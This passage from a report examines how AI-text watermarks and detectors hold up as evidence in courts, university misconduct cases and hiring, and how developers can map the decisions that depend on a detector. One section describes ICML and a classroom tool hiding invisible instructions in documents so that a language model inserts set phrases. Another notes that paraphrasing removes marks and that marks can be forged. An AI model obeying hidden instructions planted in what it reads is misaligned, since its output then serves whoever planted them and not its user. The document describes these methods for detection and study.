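| Watermarked texts detected before paraphrasing | 9 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Paraphrases of detected texts that lost the mark | 100 of 100 | 41 of 41 | 58 of 59 |
| Paraphrases of unmarked human texts flagged | 0 of 237 | 0 of 237 | 10 of 184 |

Tamim and Khan found that all three methods met the criteria for testability and peer review. All three failed on error rates, which were high and changed with the setup, and on standards, because none exist for forensic use. The methods partly met the criterion for acceptance, since researchers accept them but forensic examiners don't yet. Tamim and Khan concluded that watermark evidence from these configurations isn't good enough for court.

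The low detection rates are probably due largely to how short the texts are. The KGW and Unigram detectors flag a text if its count of green tokens is at least four standard deviations above the count expected by chance. If half the vocabulary is green, a text of 50 tokens needs 40 green ones, or 80%, but a text of 500 needs only 295, or 59%. A threat sent by phone may well be 50 tokens long, but most essays and contracts are far longer. Tamim and Khan cite an earlier study, WaterPark, in which SynthID's detection rate was 99.8% on unaltered text and 49.8% after moderate paraphrasing.

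The paraphrasing results also come from very few texts, since all 100 KGW paraphrases in the table are versions of the nine texts that the detector had caught. Paraphrasing a watermarked exhibit doesn't remove the mark from the original, which the court can still test if the chain of custody is sound. This makes Tamim and Khan's conclusion doubtful. They imagine a defence lawyer destroying the prosecution's evidence by paraphrasing the exhibit and showing that the new version no longer triggers the detector. Paraphrasing matters when someone does it before the text becomes evidence. That possibility makes a negative reading nearly worthless but does not weaken a positive one.

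False positives and forgery weaken a positive result as evidence. The SynthID detector that Tamim and Khan tested flagged 5.4% of the unmarked texts, including a standard typing-test sentence. Moving its threshold by 10% changed 93.6% of its results, so an expert would struggle to defend any particular threshold under cross-examination. These figures don't apply to the detectors that Google and Anthropic run themselves, which Tamim and Khan did not test. Those companies would have to show a court their own error rates.

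Tamim and Khan also designed a scorecard with 12 criteria, each worth up to five points. The Unigram watermark had the worst detection rate, with only 5 of its 30 texts detected, but it scored exactly 40 out of 60, the minimum for "conditionally forensic ready". A judge who relied only on the score would have favoured it. Tamim and Khan present this result as a warning about scoring evidence by points.

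### Rules for AI evidence that may never take effect

A party can also offer a reading without an expert, and it is unclear whether Rule 702 applies then. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gives the example of a witness who ran a facial recognition search but does not know how the system works. According to National Law Review, evidence that a party openly presents as machine-generated can currently get into court without a real hearing on its reliability.

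The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. Under the May 2026 version, a party that offers AI output without an expert witness would have to meet the same reliability requirements as an expert and give the other side enough notice to respond. The party would ordinarily still need an expert to explain the system to the judge, but in exceptional circumstances other proof, such as convincing validation tests, could be enough.

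The draft's explanatory note warns about "function creep", the use of a system for purposes that nobody intended. It asks judges to consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar enough to the case, and whether the training data represents the people involved. It also asks them to consider whether the output is reproducible, whether independent evaluators have examined the system, and whether the opposing party can get access to it. A developer that had tested a detector only on news articles could give a court little evidence that it works on a ransom note. Gemini's answers about the White House picture would fail the reproducibility test because they changed.

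The committee first voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish the rule for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to the law firm Proskauer. The rule drew more than 70 written comments, according to Mondaq. Some commenters argued that there was no problem to solve yet. One witness had searched the case law up to January 2026 and found no one who had tried to offer generative AI's conclusions without an expert, according to testimony published by U.S. Courts (2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that AI evidence was already appearing without experts, especially in criminal cases. Both accounts can be right, because the draft covers far more than generative AI and most of what happens in criminal cases never appears in a published opinion.

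On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to put the revised rule forward. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that by early November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules.

The committee has been even more cautious about deepfakes. At present, a party usually needs only a witness who can vouch for a recording to authenticate it. Under the working draft of Rule 901(c), someone who challenges an item as AI-generated would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it was fabricated. The party offering the item would then have to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. The first requirement would stop lawyers from casting doubt on any video just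 by calling it fake.

*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) lists eight kinds of supporting fact that the committee's reporter has proposed for meeting that first requirement. Most concern the file's history, such as missing metadata, inconsistent timestamps or gaps in the chain of custody, and none is a detector's reading. When the committee met in Boston on 15 October 2026, Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, told it that she did not expect any scientific method to be able to detect AI images in future. She said watermarks would improve but never become completely reliable. Anderson's work at OpenAI includes provenance, which gives her a professional interest in the alternative to detection but also means she knows the difficulties well.

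The committee is holding the deepfake rule in reserve because it has seen few cases. In a survey answered by 931 federal judges, 15 said a party had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake. Fakes that nobody questioned wouldn't appear in that count. Brinsa describes a Texas case in which someone was indicted in federal court after an informant gave the government fabricated recordings. The government later dropped the case, and the informant was sentenced for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established whether AI made the recordings, and nothing in the public record suggests that a forensic examination exposed them.

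Relying on people's own judgement is also risky. *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) presents a paper arguing that current rules assume judges and jurors can tell genuine media from synthetic media, or at least know when they can't. Canada may act sooner than the United States. According to Wilbur's *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (2026), Ontario's civil rules committee has been drafting rules on AI evidence and deepfakes, with the text expected in November 2026.

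Reported court decisions that depend on an AI detector's output are hard to find. The closest examples involve other kinds of AI evidence. In *Washington v. Puloka* (2024), a state judge refused to admit a phone video that the defence had sharpened with AI, because forensic video specialists did not accept the method. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), a California judge threw out a housing lawsuit after concluding that the plaintiffs had submitted a deepfake of a witness. The judge had noticed oddities in the video itself, including facial expressions that kept repeating.

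### Detector scores in university misconduct cases

Many universities already used Turnitin's plagiarism checker in marking when the company added an AI detector in April 2023. Lecturers therefore began to see AI scores, even if no one at their university had decided what the scores were for.

Turnitin says on its website that its detector may misidentify both human and AI writing, so a university shouldn't use the score as the "sole basis for adverse actions" against a student. It calls for further scrutiny, human judgement and reference to the university's own policies, as ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet* reports. Turnitin acknowledged in 2023 that about 4% of the sentences its detector flagged were human-written, so a lecturer who points to one highlighted sentence is relying on weaker evidence than the overall score.

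The University at Buffalo turned Turnitin's advice into a rule by requiring instructors to have evidence beyond the detector's result. It decides misconduct cases on the preponderance of the evidence, meaning that a violation must be more likely than not. A Buffalo student still had to prove that she hadn't cheated after Turnitin flagged three of her assignments. She succeeded, and the petition she then started against the software gathered more than 1,000 signatures.

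Additional evidence is more useful when it is independent of the detector's score. A second detector may react to the same plain style as the first, so two flags may not be much stronger evidence than one. A 0% score from a detector that misses a lot of AI text is also weak evidence of innocence. Drafts, a document's edit history and a conversation about the argument are better evidence because they concern how the student did the work. Some people have relied on ChatGPT's judgement, which is even worse evidence than a detector's score. ABA Journal describes a lawyer who asked ChatGPT about seven excerpts of his own writing from before the pandemic. ChatGPT gave each one at least a 30% chance of being AI-written, and one of them 60% to 80%.

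Adelphi University, a private university in New York State, found Orion Newby guilty of misconduct after Turnitin rated one of his essays as 100% AI-generated. Newby submitted results from other detectors that rated it as 0% AI-generated. In January 2026 a New York court overturned the finding because Adelphi had not given Newby the appeal that its own procedures required and had relied too heavily on Turnitin. When New York courts review a private university's disciplinary decisions, they ask mainly whether it followed its own rules and had a rational basis for its decision. The ruling therefore doesn't establish how accurate Turnitin is, and because it came from a trial court, it doesn't bind other courts.

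In *Harris v. Adams* (2024), a federal court in Massachusetts refused to order Hingham High School to undo its punishment of a student for using AI in a history project. Turnitin had flagged the work, and the teacher then checked the edit history and found that the student had spent about 52 minutes in the document, while most classmates had spent seven to nine hours. The work also cited books that don't exist. With this evidence, the school would have had a strong case even without the detector score.

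### Universities that stopped using detectors

Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023, a few months after its launch. Turnitin had reported a false positive rate of about 1%, so the detector could have wrongly flagged about 750 of the roughly 75,000 papers Vanderbilt had submitted in the previous year (Do, 2026, *AI detectors and the fairness gap*).

That calculation shows how many students a small error rate can affect, but not what share of flags would be wrong. Suppose AI wrote 12% of the 75,000 papers, and the detector caught 85% of those and flagged 1% of the rest. It would flag 7,650 AI papers and 660 human ones, so 92% of flags would be correct. A university could reasonably use those flags to decide whom to talk to, but if it used them as verdicts, it would punish hundreds of innocent students every year.

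Other universities have legal reasons for avoiding detectors, which would apply even if the detectors never made a mistake. Arcadia University in Pennsylvania let its contract for Turnitin's AI detector lapse on its lawyers' advice, because the terms had changed, and suspended the service in June 2026, according to Arcadia University's *10/15/2026* (2026). The University of Kentucky has no institutional licence for any detector. Its teaching centre, University of Kentucky CELT, advises against using detectors in assessment, partly because uploading a student's work may breach privacy law or the student's rights in the work.

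The Kentucky centre also warns about the students detectors miss. If a detector catches only some AI use, the university investigates some students closely and others not at all, even when they did the same thing. But giving up detectors doesn't remove that unfairness, since lecturers then rely on their own suspicions. Universities also remain under just as much pressure to act on AI use. Do cites a 2026 survey in which 12% of UK undergraduates said they put AI-generated text directly into their work, up from 3% in 2024.

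### Students writing in a second language

The best-known evidence of unfairness comes from 2023, when Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of these essays as AI-written, but they made very few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. Many detectors of that period measured how predictable the wording was, and people writing carefully in a second language tend to use common words and simple sentences. When Liang and colleagues used ChatGPT to vary the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the false positive rate fell to about 12%.

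That 61% comes from tests of seven early detectors, which didn't include Turnitin's. Later in 2023, Turnitin tested its detector on texts of at least 300 words and reported false positive rates of 1.4% for second-language writers and 1.3% for native speakers. Pangram has reported that its detector flagged none of the same 91 TOEFL essays. Both companies were testing their own products. The TOEFL essays had also been public for some time, so good results on them are less convincing than good results on new essays. Do, who runs an education technology company, also cites a study in which a detector flagged none of 160 genuine student assignments.

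The evidence no longer supports a general claim that detectors flag most second-language writers, but it doesn't show that the problem has gone. Results vary by detector, and a university's students may differ from those in a vendor's test. Do recommends that universities publish the false positive rate they are assuming and check it against their own share of international students. Watermarks could also bring back a gap between native and non-native writers. In Xie and colleagues' simulation, permitted grammar correction left a stronger watermark in non-native writers' essays.

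### Hidden instructions for peer reviewers

*On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless, 2026) describes how the machine learning conference ICML hid watermarks in the papers it sent to reviewers in 2026. Each paper contained an instruction, invisible to people, telling a language model to include two particular phrases in its review. The watermark was therefore in the text the AI read, rather than a statistical pattern in its output. The organisers chose the phrases at random from a very long list, so an honest reviewer was extremely unlikely to use both.

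ICML had two sets of rules for reviewers, one banning language models and the other allowing limited use. It applied the hidden test to reviewers who had agreed to the ban. People checked the flagged reviews, and in March 2026 the conference rejected 497 papers submitted by reviewers who had broken the rule.

This signal suited the decision unusually well. The organisers could calculate the chance of a false positive in advance, and because the rule banned all use of language models, they didn't have to separate permitted from forbidden help. But the penalty also fell on co-authors who might have had nothing to do with the review. The test missed anyone who removed the instruction or used a model that ignored it, and it will probably catch fewer people now that reviewers know about it.

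Aiersilan and colleagues built a web tool that adds an invisible instruction to a classroom assignment. If a student pastes the assignment into a chatbot, the chatbot is supposed to end its answer with a fixed code. In tests with four assignments, six of the 13 model configurations never produced the code. The researchers haven't tested the tool on real students, who could easily spot the code and delete it. Finding the code in a student's work would still be good evidence of copying from a chatbot, but its absence would be little evidence that the student hadn't used one.

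The University of Kentucky's teaching centre strongly discourages such traps because they set teachers and students against each other. Aiersilan and colleagues partly anticipate this objection by recommending that teachers disclose the method. Their tool also always includes an instruction for the chatbot to remind students to do their own work and disclose any AI help, so even a student who only asks a chatbot to explain the assignment would see the reminder.

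### Detection in hiring

There is very little public evidence about how employers use AI detection. Companies rarely explain why they rejected an applicant, and most of what is known comes from security warnings or firms that sell detection.

In June 2022 the FBI warned that people were using deepfakes and stolen personal information in interviews for remote jobs. KnowBe4, an American security-training company, disclosed in 2024 that it had hired a North Korean operative as a software engineer after four video interviews. The applicant had used a stock photograph altered with AI, and the company found out when its security software detected the new employee's computer loading malware. In 2025 Pindrop, which sells deepfake detection, publicised a case in which someone had applied for a job at Pindrop using a deepfaked face. These cases show that some applicants use AI to disguise themselves,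 but not how often detectors wrongly flag honest applicants, such as people with a poor connection or a video filter.

There is even less evidence about written applications. Jabarian and Imas tested detectors on human résumés, and a 2025 study in the *Journal of Graduate Medical Education* examined their accuracy on the personal statements of doctors applying for specialist training, but neither measured how many employers use detectors. The ghostwriter Sally McGraw's lost commission is still one of the few documented cases in which someone was turned down for work after a flag, and the client denied that the flag was the deciding factor.

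An employer also needs to know what a flag is evidence of. A deepfake in an interview can mean that the applicant is lying about who they are, but an AI-written cover letter may mean only that the applicant used a tool the employer's own staff use every day. Unless the job advertisement prohibited AI help, the applicant hasn't broken any rule.

### Who can contest a reading

The opportunity to contest a reading depends on the institution far more than on the detector.

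| Setting | Who can contest the reading | Standard of proof | Cost of contesting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal trial | The defendant, through a lawyer and possibly an expert | The judge must find an expert's method more likely than not reliable; guilt requires proof beyond reasonable doubt | Expert fees and months of delay, possibly in custody |
| Civil trial | Either party | The same test for the expert's method; the verdict usually requires a claim to be more likely than not true | Legal and expert fees, which may exceed the sum in dispute |
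| University misconduct case | The student, first within the university and sometimes in court | Varies; Buffalo requires a violation to be more likely than not | Time, stress and perhaps a delayed degree; a lawyer if the case goes to court |
| Job application | Usually nobody, because the applicant isn't told | None | No procedure to pay for; the applicant has already lost the job |

Plaintiffs suing the company Eightfold want courts to apply consumer-report law to hiring software. If they succeed, job applicants in the United States may gain some rights.

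Students can usually contest a detector's result, but they often have to document their innocence. ABA Journal describes a law student who defeated an accusation with eight weeks of drafts and feedback. An honest student who wrote the same brief in one night, without saving earlier versions, would have had much less evidence. Do argues that the burden of proof should rest with the university's process, not the student.

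A court can order a party to disclose how it obtained a detector reading, and an expert may be able to repeat the test. But a student accused because of Claude's watermark can't repeat the test, because the text detector isn't open to the public.

Even in criminal cases, the protections in the table apply late in the process. The Federal Rules of Evidence mostly don't apply to grand juries, which decide whether to indict, and most federal defendants plead guilty before any trial. *'Defense by ChatGPT'* (Cole, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department has already used the detector Pangram. If prosecutors bring a charge or a defendant accepts a plea deal partly because of a detector's reading, a judge may never examine whether the reading was reliable.

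## How can a developer trace dependent decisions on paper?

Before releasing a signal, a developer with a few colleagues and a spreadsheet can find many of the decisions that will depend on it. Documentation specialists, safety engineers and security researchers have developed methods that help, though mostly for other purposes. The methods differ mainly in whether they start from the system's purpose, the path its output takes, or the decision or harm at the end of that path. To compare them, suppose a company is about to release a detector for its own text watermark.

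### Starting from the intended use

The simplest method is to write down what the signal is for. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page "model card" with each trained model. On the card, the developer states the primary intended uses and users, such as hobbyists or businesses, and lists out-of-scope uses, settings where people might try the model but shouldn't. Mitchell and colleagues took the idea of listing out-of-scope uses from warning labels on food and toys, and one of their examples is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens". The card also gives the decision thresholds.

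The watermark detector's intended use might be checking whether the company's model generated the wording of an English passage of at least 400 words. Out-of-scope uses might include deciding who wrote a text or whether a writer broke a rule. These entries work best when they name a decision. A member of a misconduct panel may not realise that "not for high-stakes use" covers their work, but they would if the entry said "not for deciding whether a student broke a course's AI rules".

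A model card takes little time to write, and writing one makes the developer separate validated uses from other uses. But the developer can list only the uses it already has in mind, and the card has no field for who will make a decision, what rule they will follow, or what will happen to the person affected. Deployers can also ignore the card. Mitchell and colleagues published two sample cards, and the one for Perspective's toxicity model excluded fully automated moderation and judgements about specific individuals, yet FACEIT used the model's scores to ban players.

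NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) divides the management of AI risk into four functions, called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. In Map, an organisation works out who will use a system, for what, and with what effects. In the companion guidance, *Map*, NIST tells organisations to expect that people will reuse, repurpose and possibly misuse any widely deployed AI tool, whatever its makers intended.

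Several of the suggested actions help find dependent decisions. The developer documents settings outside the intended use and reviews "off-label" uses. It also examines how a change in the system's performance would alter later decisions. In NIST's example, changing a model's objective affects how many candidates get a job interview. The watermark company would ask how many more students would face a hearing if it loosened its threshold. It would also record whether another AI system depends on the output, such as a plagiarism checker that uses the watermark reading in its own score. It would then estimate how likely and how serious each effect is from past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and comments from outsiders.

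The Map guidance contains about a hundred suggested actions but offers little help with choosing among them or finding off-label uses. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) fills part of this gap. It addresses much larger dangers than a wrongly accused student, but its steps work for small ones too. The team lists uses that the company might want to pursue, uses that customers might attempt on their own, and malicious or accidental misuses. Product, operations, policy, ethics and user-experience staff take part throughout. Security staff help with the misuses, and marketing and sales staff with the beneficial uses. Sales staff are easy to overlook, but they may already have taken calls from universities asking whether the detector can catch students who cheat.

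NIST is revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST will probably keep the advice about repurposing but may drop the advice to recruit demographically diverse teams.

ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in 2025, gives guidance on assessing how an AI system affects individuals and society. An organisation following it first decides who is responsible for the assessment, when to carry it out, and which uses are sensitive enough to need closer scrutiny or restriction. It then describes the system, its intended and unintended uses, its data and model, and where and in which languages people will use it. Next it identifies everyone with an interest in the system and considers the foreseeable benefits and harms to them, including harms from failures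 and misuse. It records measures to address the harms, has someone approve the assessment, and reviews it as circumstances change.

The standard contributes to a dependency map mainly by covering people who never use the system, such as the student whose essay a lecturer checks. Its weakness is that what counts as "foreseeable" depends on who does the assessment. A company could complete every part of it without learning any university's misconduct rules.

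### Following the output across organisations

The company may not know which universities have its detector's readings. A plagiarism checker might buy access to the detector, show the result on a lecturer's dashboard, and pass it to the misconduct office's case software. In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) point out that organisations usually lose sight of data once it crosses a technical boundary or passes to another organisation. They propose recording the whole chain, including each decision's inputs, how it was made and its effects.

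Each system in the chain would log which organisation supplied the data, what the system did with it and which organisation received the result. Investigators could use the log to trace a bad decision to its source. A company could also use it to spot new uses early, for example through an alert when a reading goes to an unexpected recipient. Singh and colleagues suggest that a company get these records from other firms by making them a condition of the contract. The watermark company could require the plagiarism checker to report who receives its readings and for which decisions. Before release, the company could at least ask its partners to draw the chain they plan to build, then check the drawing in a small pilot.

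This method is good at finding intermediaries and their customers, whom the developer would otherwise never hear about. It misses informal uses, such as a lecturer reading a result off the screen and mentioning it to a colleague. A log also doesn't record how anyone interpreted the reading, which was the gap in Botometer's server logs. Keeping a log can also be dangerous. If a newsroom checks a leaked document, for example, a record of that check could help someone find the leaker. Singh and colleagues present decision provenance as a direction for research, so a developer can't buy a finished system.

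### Working back from a harm

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for systems such as aircraft, where accidents can happen even though every part works as its designers intended. Oversight signals can fail in the same way. With a translated essay, the detector, the lecturer and the panel can all work as intended, and an innocent student still fails. Leveson and John Thomas set out four steps in their *STPA Handbook* (2018), which the watermark company could follow like this:

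1. Define the loss and the situation that leads to it. The loss is that a student fails for doing something the course allows. The dangerous situation is that the panel treats the student as a rule-breaker without evidence of how they worked.
2. Draw who directs whom and what information comes back. The company writes the documentation and designs the results page, the lecturer decides whether to report a student, and the panel decides the case. The student's appeal goes to the university. If no line on the drawing runs from the appeal back to the company, the company will never hear about its false positives.
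3. List the ways each decision could cause the loss. STPA asks about acting, failing to act, acting at the wrong time, and stopping too soon or carrying on too long. The panel might convict a student who used only permitted translation, fail to consider the student's disclosure, decide before the student has handed over drafts, or leave a finding on record after a successful appeal.
4. Work out why the decision-maker would do this. Perhaps the panel takes "watermark detected" to mean "AI wrote this". That could happen because the results page shows the same words for a translated essay and an invented one, because the lecturer's report left out the student's disclosure, or because the university's form has no box for translation.

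The fourth step is the most useful because each explanation suggests something specific to change. STPA doesn't estimate how often anything happens, though, and a full analysis can take weeks. The analysts also choose the losses and draw the diagram, so they will leave out any decision they don't know about. A developer should probably reserve the method for a few severe harms.

SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization), the Carnegie Mellon alternative to CVSS, starts from the decision instead. The analyst identifies a stakeholder and the choices open to them. A company that runs the software, for example, can put off a patch, install it at the next scheduled update, install it sooner, or install it immediately. The analyst includes only information that could change this choice, such as whether attackers already exploit the flaw, how exposed the company's system is, and whether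 a failure could hurt people. The analyst then uses a decision tree to get from this information to one of the four choices. The software's maker, who has to decide how urgently to write the patch, uses a different tree.

A misconduct panel's decision tree might start with whether the course permits AI help, then whether the student disclosed any, then whether there are drafts, and then the watermark reading. Drawing the tree may show that the reading never changes the outcome. If the panel would clear any student with convincing drafts and wouldn't convict without an admission or a false citation, the watermark affects only whom the panel investigates. The reading then only has to be accurate enough to justify a conversation with the student, which is a much easier standard to meet. But the method depends on knowing the stakeholders and their real choices, so a developer that guesses at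 a panel's tree may get it wrong.

### Comparing required performance with achievable performance

Once a developer knows about a decision, it has to judge whether the signal is good enough for it. In *AI Mismatches*, Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025) developed a way to do this before anyone builds the system. They began with 478 cases of harm from two public databases and earlier research, and merged similar ones into 261. They then added 64 widely used AI applications and 449 industry case studies, for a total of 774 cases. From these cases they drew seven factors that indicate trouble and turned each into a matrix, a three-by-three grid on which a team places its idea. The first three matrices in this table are the main ones, and the other four help a team fill them in. The last column applies the matrices to a misconduct panel that uses the watermark detector.

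| Matrix | What the team compares | Watermark detector and misconduct panel |
|---|---|---|
| Required performance | Performance the task needs and performance the team can expect | The panel needs strong evidence of a broken rule; the detector gives strong evidence only of a mark |
| Disparate performance | Expected gap between groups and the importance of avoiding it | Students who translate their own drafts face more flags, and a university must treat them fairly |
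| Cost of errors | Expected performance and the severity of errors | Even a few errors are serious if students fail because of them |
| Data quality | Quality of the data and the task's tolerance for poor data | The company has few test essays whose writing history it knows |
| Model unobservables | Importance of missing information and its effect on performance | The detector has no access to drafts or course rules, and both can decide a case |
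| Expectation of errors | How often users expect errors and how many the task can tolerate | Panel members may expect almost none and can tolerate few |
| Error detection and mitigation | Ease of noticing an error and the effort of correcting it | A wrong finding is hard to notice without drafts and slow to undo |

Two systems in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, show why the decision matters as much as the model. Both use public records to predict whether a child will enter foster care. Hotline workers use the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide whether to investigate a family, so a false positive can contribute to separating a child from their parents. Hello Baby uses its prediction to offer new parents support, which they can decline. A false positive there leads to an unnecessary offer, and families the model misses can still get basic services. Saxena and colleagues conclude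 that Hello Baby is useful with only moderate accuracy, but that the screening tool is unlikely to be as accurate as it needs to be.

Saxena and colleagues also describe a case of repurposing. Thomson Reuters sold fraud detection to banks and shops, which had clean transaction data and could freeze a suspicious payment until someone reviewed it. It then acquired a similar product for public agencies, which used benefit records, credit reports and social media to judge whether people were applying for benefits dishonestly. They report that this system left about 600,000 people in California without essential services even though their claims were legitimate. Both products flagged fraud, but the one for public agencies relied on worse data, and its mistakes could leave someone without income.

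The matrices don't give numbers, and people may disagree about whether a detector's performance is "good" or "excellent". Saxena and colleagues tried them on six systems with known outcomes, so hindsight may have made the warnings look clearer than they would have been beforehand. The researchers also left out deliberate misuse, such as deepfake pornography and identity theft. A team using only the matrices might never consider whether someone could forge a watermark to discredit a writer.

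### A combined procedure

The procedure below and the table in the next part are original to this reference. They combine methods that have been used or proposed elsewhere, but nobody has tested the combination.

1. **Write down what the signal measures.** Use the model card fields, and include the material tested, the minimum length and the error rates. Lawyers should read this too, because some legal duties depend on the purpose a developer states.
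2. **List the decisions.** Bring together the staff whom Barrett and colleagues recommend and work through the off-label uses in NIST's guidance. Give each decision its own row, since one university can make several. Language-model tools that suggest further uses can lengthen the list.
3. **Trace where the output goes.** Ask every partner who will receive the readings and what those recipients will do with them, and add any new decisions.
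4. **Write the question each decision-maker is really asking.** As in SSVC, start from their choices, then note what other evidence they have and whether the signal would change the outcome.
5. **Record the rule and estimate the errors.** Fill in the threshold, the base rate, the cost of each error and the chance to appeal. Write "unknown" rather than guess.
6. **Work back from the worst harms.** Use STPA on the few rows where an error could do most damage, and ask separately how someone could cause that harm on purpose.
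7. **Decide whether the use is validated.** Compare the performance the decision needs with the test results, using the matrices to look for gaps.
8. **Rank the rows.** Put the uses that the evidence already supports at the bottom. Order the rest by the worst harm to one person, then by how likely someone is to catch the error in time, then by how many people it could affect.

The seventh step may require a new test. In August 2026, NIST published a draft four-stage method for building evaluations around an organisation's own objectives, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). A developer could use a similar method to test a detector on translated coursework instead of relying on a general benchmark.

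The ranking does not add up points, because a high score in one column could then hide a disaster in another, as happened with Tamim and Khan's scorecard.

### The procedure applied to a text watermark detector

Suppose the company has tested its detector on English passages of at least 400 words. At a p-value threshold of 0.01, it catches 90% of passages whose words the model chose, including translations, and flags 1% of unmarked ones. The company plans to let anyone use the detector. These figures and the base rates below are invented for illustration.

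The fifth step needs a small addition to the usual formula, because a text can carry the mark for an innocent reason. Let b be the share of cases in which the person did what the decision-maker is looking for, and m the share that carry the mark for a permitted reason. If d is the detection rate for both groups and f is the false positive rate for unmarked text, then

positive predictive value = (d × b) ÷ (d × b + d × m + f × (1 − b − m))

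A hypothetical university receives 10,000 essays a year. In 800 of them, the model wrote the essay against the rules. In another 400, the student wrote a draft in another language and had the model translate it, which the rules allow. The detector flags 720 of the forbidden essays, 360 of the translations and 88 of the 8,800 essays without a watermark. Of these 1,168 flags, 92% are correct if a flag means that the essay carries a watermark, but only 62% are correct if it means that the student broke the rules.

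A stricter threshold would barely help. At a p-value of 0.0001, the detector would flag only about one unmarked essay. If it still flagged 85% of the marked ones, it would flag 680 rule-breakers and 340 students with permitted translations, so a third of the flagged students would still be innocent. To spare them, the panel needs to know about the translation, which no improvement to the detector can reveal.

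The full map has seven rows, in order of priority.

| Rank, decision-maker and decision | Question really asked | Threshold | Base rate | Cost of each error | Appeal | Other evidence | Validated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prosecutor links a suspect to a written threat | Did this suspect write it? | None set | Unknown | False flag: an innocent person faces charges. Miss: a lost lead | Through a lawyer, often late | Device and account records, witnesses | No. The mark doesn't identify the user, and many threats are too short |
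| 2. Employer rejects an application | Can this person do the job? | 0.01, applied by screening software | Unknown | False flag: a capable applicant loses the job. Miss: a weak applicant gets an interview | None | Supervised task, interview, references | No. Nobody has shown that the mark predicts ability |
| 3. University panel charges a student | Did the student break this course's rules? | 0.01 | 8% | False flag: an honest student fails. Miss: a cheat passes | Within the university | Drafts, edit history, a conversation | No. The tests covered the mark, not the rules |
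| 4. Newsroom rejects a leaked letter as a forgery | Did the named person send it? | None set | Unknown | False flag: a true story is lost or an honest source is discredited. Miss: the newsroom publishes a fake | A request for a correction | The source, the supposed sender, the file's history | No. A real sender may have used the model |
| 5. Platform labels long posts "AI-generated" | Did AI create this post? | 0.01, automatic | 5% | False flag: a misleading label on someone's own work. Miss: AI text without a label | Complaint form | The writer's disclosure | Partly. Not for translated or edited posts |
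| 6. Developer removes its model's text from training data | Did our model choose these words? | 0.05, automatic | 3% | False flag: some human text is lost. Miss: a model trains on its own output | None | Date and source of the text | Yes, for long English text |
| 7. University office estimates AI use in coursework | How much coursework passes through this model? | 0.01, corrected for known error rates | 12% | Either error: the office redesigns assessments for the wrong problem | None needed | Anonymous survey | Yes, for long English essays |

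The prosecutor's row comes first because an innocent person could lose their freedom, and because the evidence doesn't address the question at all.

The employer and the university panel are harder to rank. A misconduct finding can do more lasting damage than one lost job. But several employers may buy the same screening software, so an applicant who translates their own cover letter could be rejected repeatedly without learning why. Students at least know about the accusation and can produce drafts. If the company restricted the detector to vetted institutions, as Anthropic does, few employers could run it and the panel would move up to second.

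The newsroom's errors could also ruin someone's reputation, but journalists can usually call the source and the supposed sender before they publish. This row needs special attention in the sixth step because someone could misuse the mark deliberately. An ally of the sender could have the model lightly reword a genuine, damaging letter and circulate the marked copy. A newsroom that treated the mark as proof of forgery would then help suppress a true story.

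The platform affects far more people, though less seriously. If it checks 100,000 long posts a day, of which the model composed 5% and translated or polished another 3%, it will label about 8,100 of them. About 3,600 of those labels will be misleading, including 2,700 on posts that people wrote and the model only translated or polished.

When the university office corrects the same 1,168 flags for the error rates, it gets (0.1168 − 0.01) ÷ (0.90 − 0.01), or 12%. This is the share of essays that carry the mark. The office would be wrong to report that 12% of students cheated, because a third of those essays were permitted translations.

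Three of the first four rows have no known base rate, and the company can't work out the missing rates from its own test data. It would have to ask prosecutors, employers and journalists how they would use a reading and how often the thing they are looking for occurs. If they don't know the rate either, the company can't claim that a flag is probably correct in those decisions, however accurate the detector is.

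NIST wants risk management to continue throughout a system's life, and Barrett and colleagues recommend revisiting the list of uses and misuses at important milestones or at least once a year. The watermark company should also review a row whenever a deployer changes its rule. If a second university adopted the detector and banned translation, the 360 flagged translations in the example would be correct flags there, though they would still be false flags at the first university.

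## How can a developer find uses it has not thought of?

When colleagues draw up a dependency map in a meeting, it contains only the decisions they can think of. Developers also tend to write little about uses, even when a form has a section for them. *ExploreGen* (Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Developers had completed the sections on intended uses and on risks in only 17% to 23% of the cards. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2024) analysed 265 model documents that discussed ethics. The documents mentioned most risks only briefly, and the few remedies they suggested were rarely concrete enough to act on.

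To find decisions it has missed, a developer can use software that suggests them. It can also look for them at the institutions that make them and among the first people to use the signal.

### Software that suggests uses

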